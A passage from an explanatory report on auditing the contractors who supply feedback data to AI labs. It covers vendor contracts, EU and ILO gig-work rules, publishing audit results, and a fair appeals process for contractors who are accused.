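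None of this is possible unless the lab's contract with the vendor gives the auditor access to login, device and payment records, and binds any subcontractors who supply workers. The contract could also state who pays for replacement data, so that a vendor doesn't lose more by reporting a problem than by hiding it.

### What the law allows

According to Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy*, the European Union's directive bars digital labour platforms from processing workers' private conversations, data from outside working time, or data about their emotional or psychological state, and allows them to process biometric data only for authentication. If a vendor counts as a platform under the directive, it could probably compare a contractor's face with a passport photo, but software that judges whether someone sounds nervous would be hard to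 justify. Screenshots are a risk because they can capture private messages.

Under the EU Platform Work Directive, people who work through an intermediary must get the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by hiring through another firm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, describe uncertainty over how governments would do this, so an auditor would need advice for each country.

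Many contractors live outside the European Union. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted what Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. Most contractors aren't employees, but the treaty also covers self-employed people, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* adds that workers should have access to explanations and human review of significant automated decisions, such as a refusal to pay.

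Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, points out that the treaty has no effect in a country until that country ratifies it and puts it into national law. Until then, a contractor there may have no right to an explanation beyond what the vendor offers.

### What to publish, and how to hear appeals

A lab could publish the main results of an audit but keep the exact warning signs secret, to avoid teaching anyone how to evade detection. Readers would need to know how many contractors and submissions the auditor examined, how the auditor chose them, and what share of planted cases the auditor found. The lab should give separate figures, with ranges, for false identities, shared accounts and forbidden AI use. It could also say what it did with the affected data.

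Auditors will accuse some honest people, so an audit needs an appeal process from the start. A fair process might work as follows, though nobody has tested it on feedback workers. The contractor learns which submissions are in question and whether the suspicion concerns identity, AI use or quality. The vendor keeps paying for undisputed work. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first reviewer's verdict, examines the evidence along with any drafts, notes or explanation from the contractor.

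The contractor could also ask to do similar tasks under supervision. A good result would show that they have the skill, but not that they did the earlier work themselves. A poor result shouldn't be taken as proof that they didn't, since people make more mistakes when their income depends on a test.

The lab should publish the number of successful appeals. If it accuses 100 people and 12 are cleared on appeal, at least 12% of the accusations were wrong.
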